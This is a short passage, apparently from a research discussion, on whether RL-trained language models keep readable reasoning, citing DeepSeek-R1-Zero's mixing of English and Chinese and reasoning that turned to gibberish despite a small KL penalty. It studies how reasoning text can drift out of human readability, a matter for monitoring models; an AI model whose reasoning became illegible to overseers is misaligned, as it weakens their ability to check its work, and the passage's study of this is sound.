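Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested Theorem 3. They point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing the mixing made the text easier to read but lowered performance. This fits their claim, although the penalty targeted one habit and was not a KL anchor. A direct test would vary the strength of an anchor and measure both readability and reward. A weak anchor does not guarantee readable text, since the responses to Wang and colleagues' sail problem turned to gibberish even with a KL penalty of 0.001.
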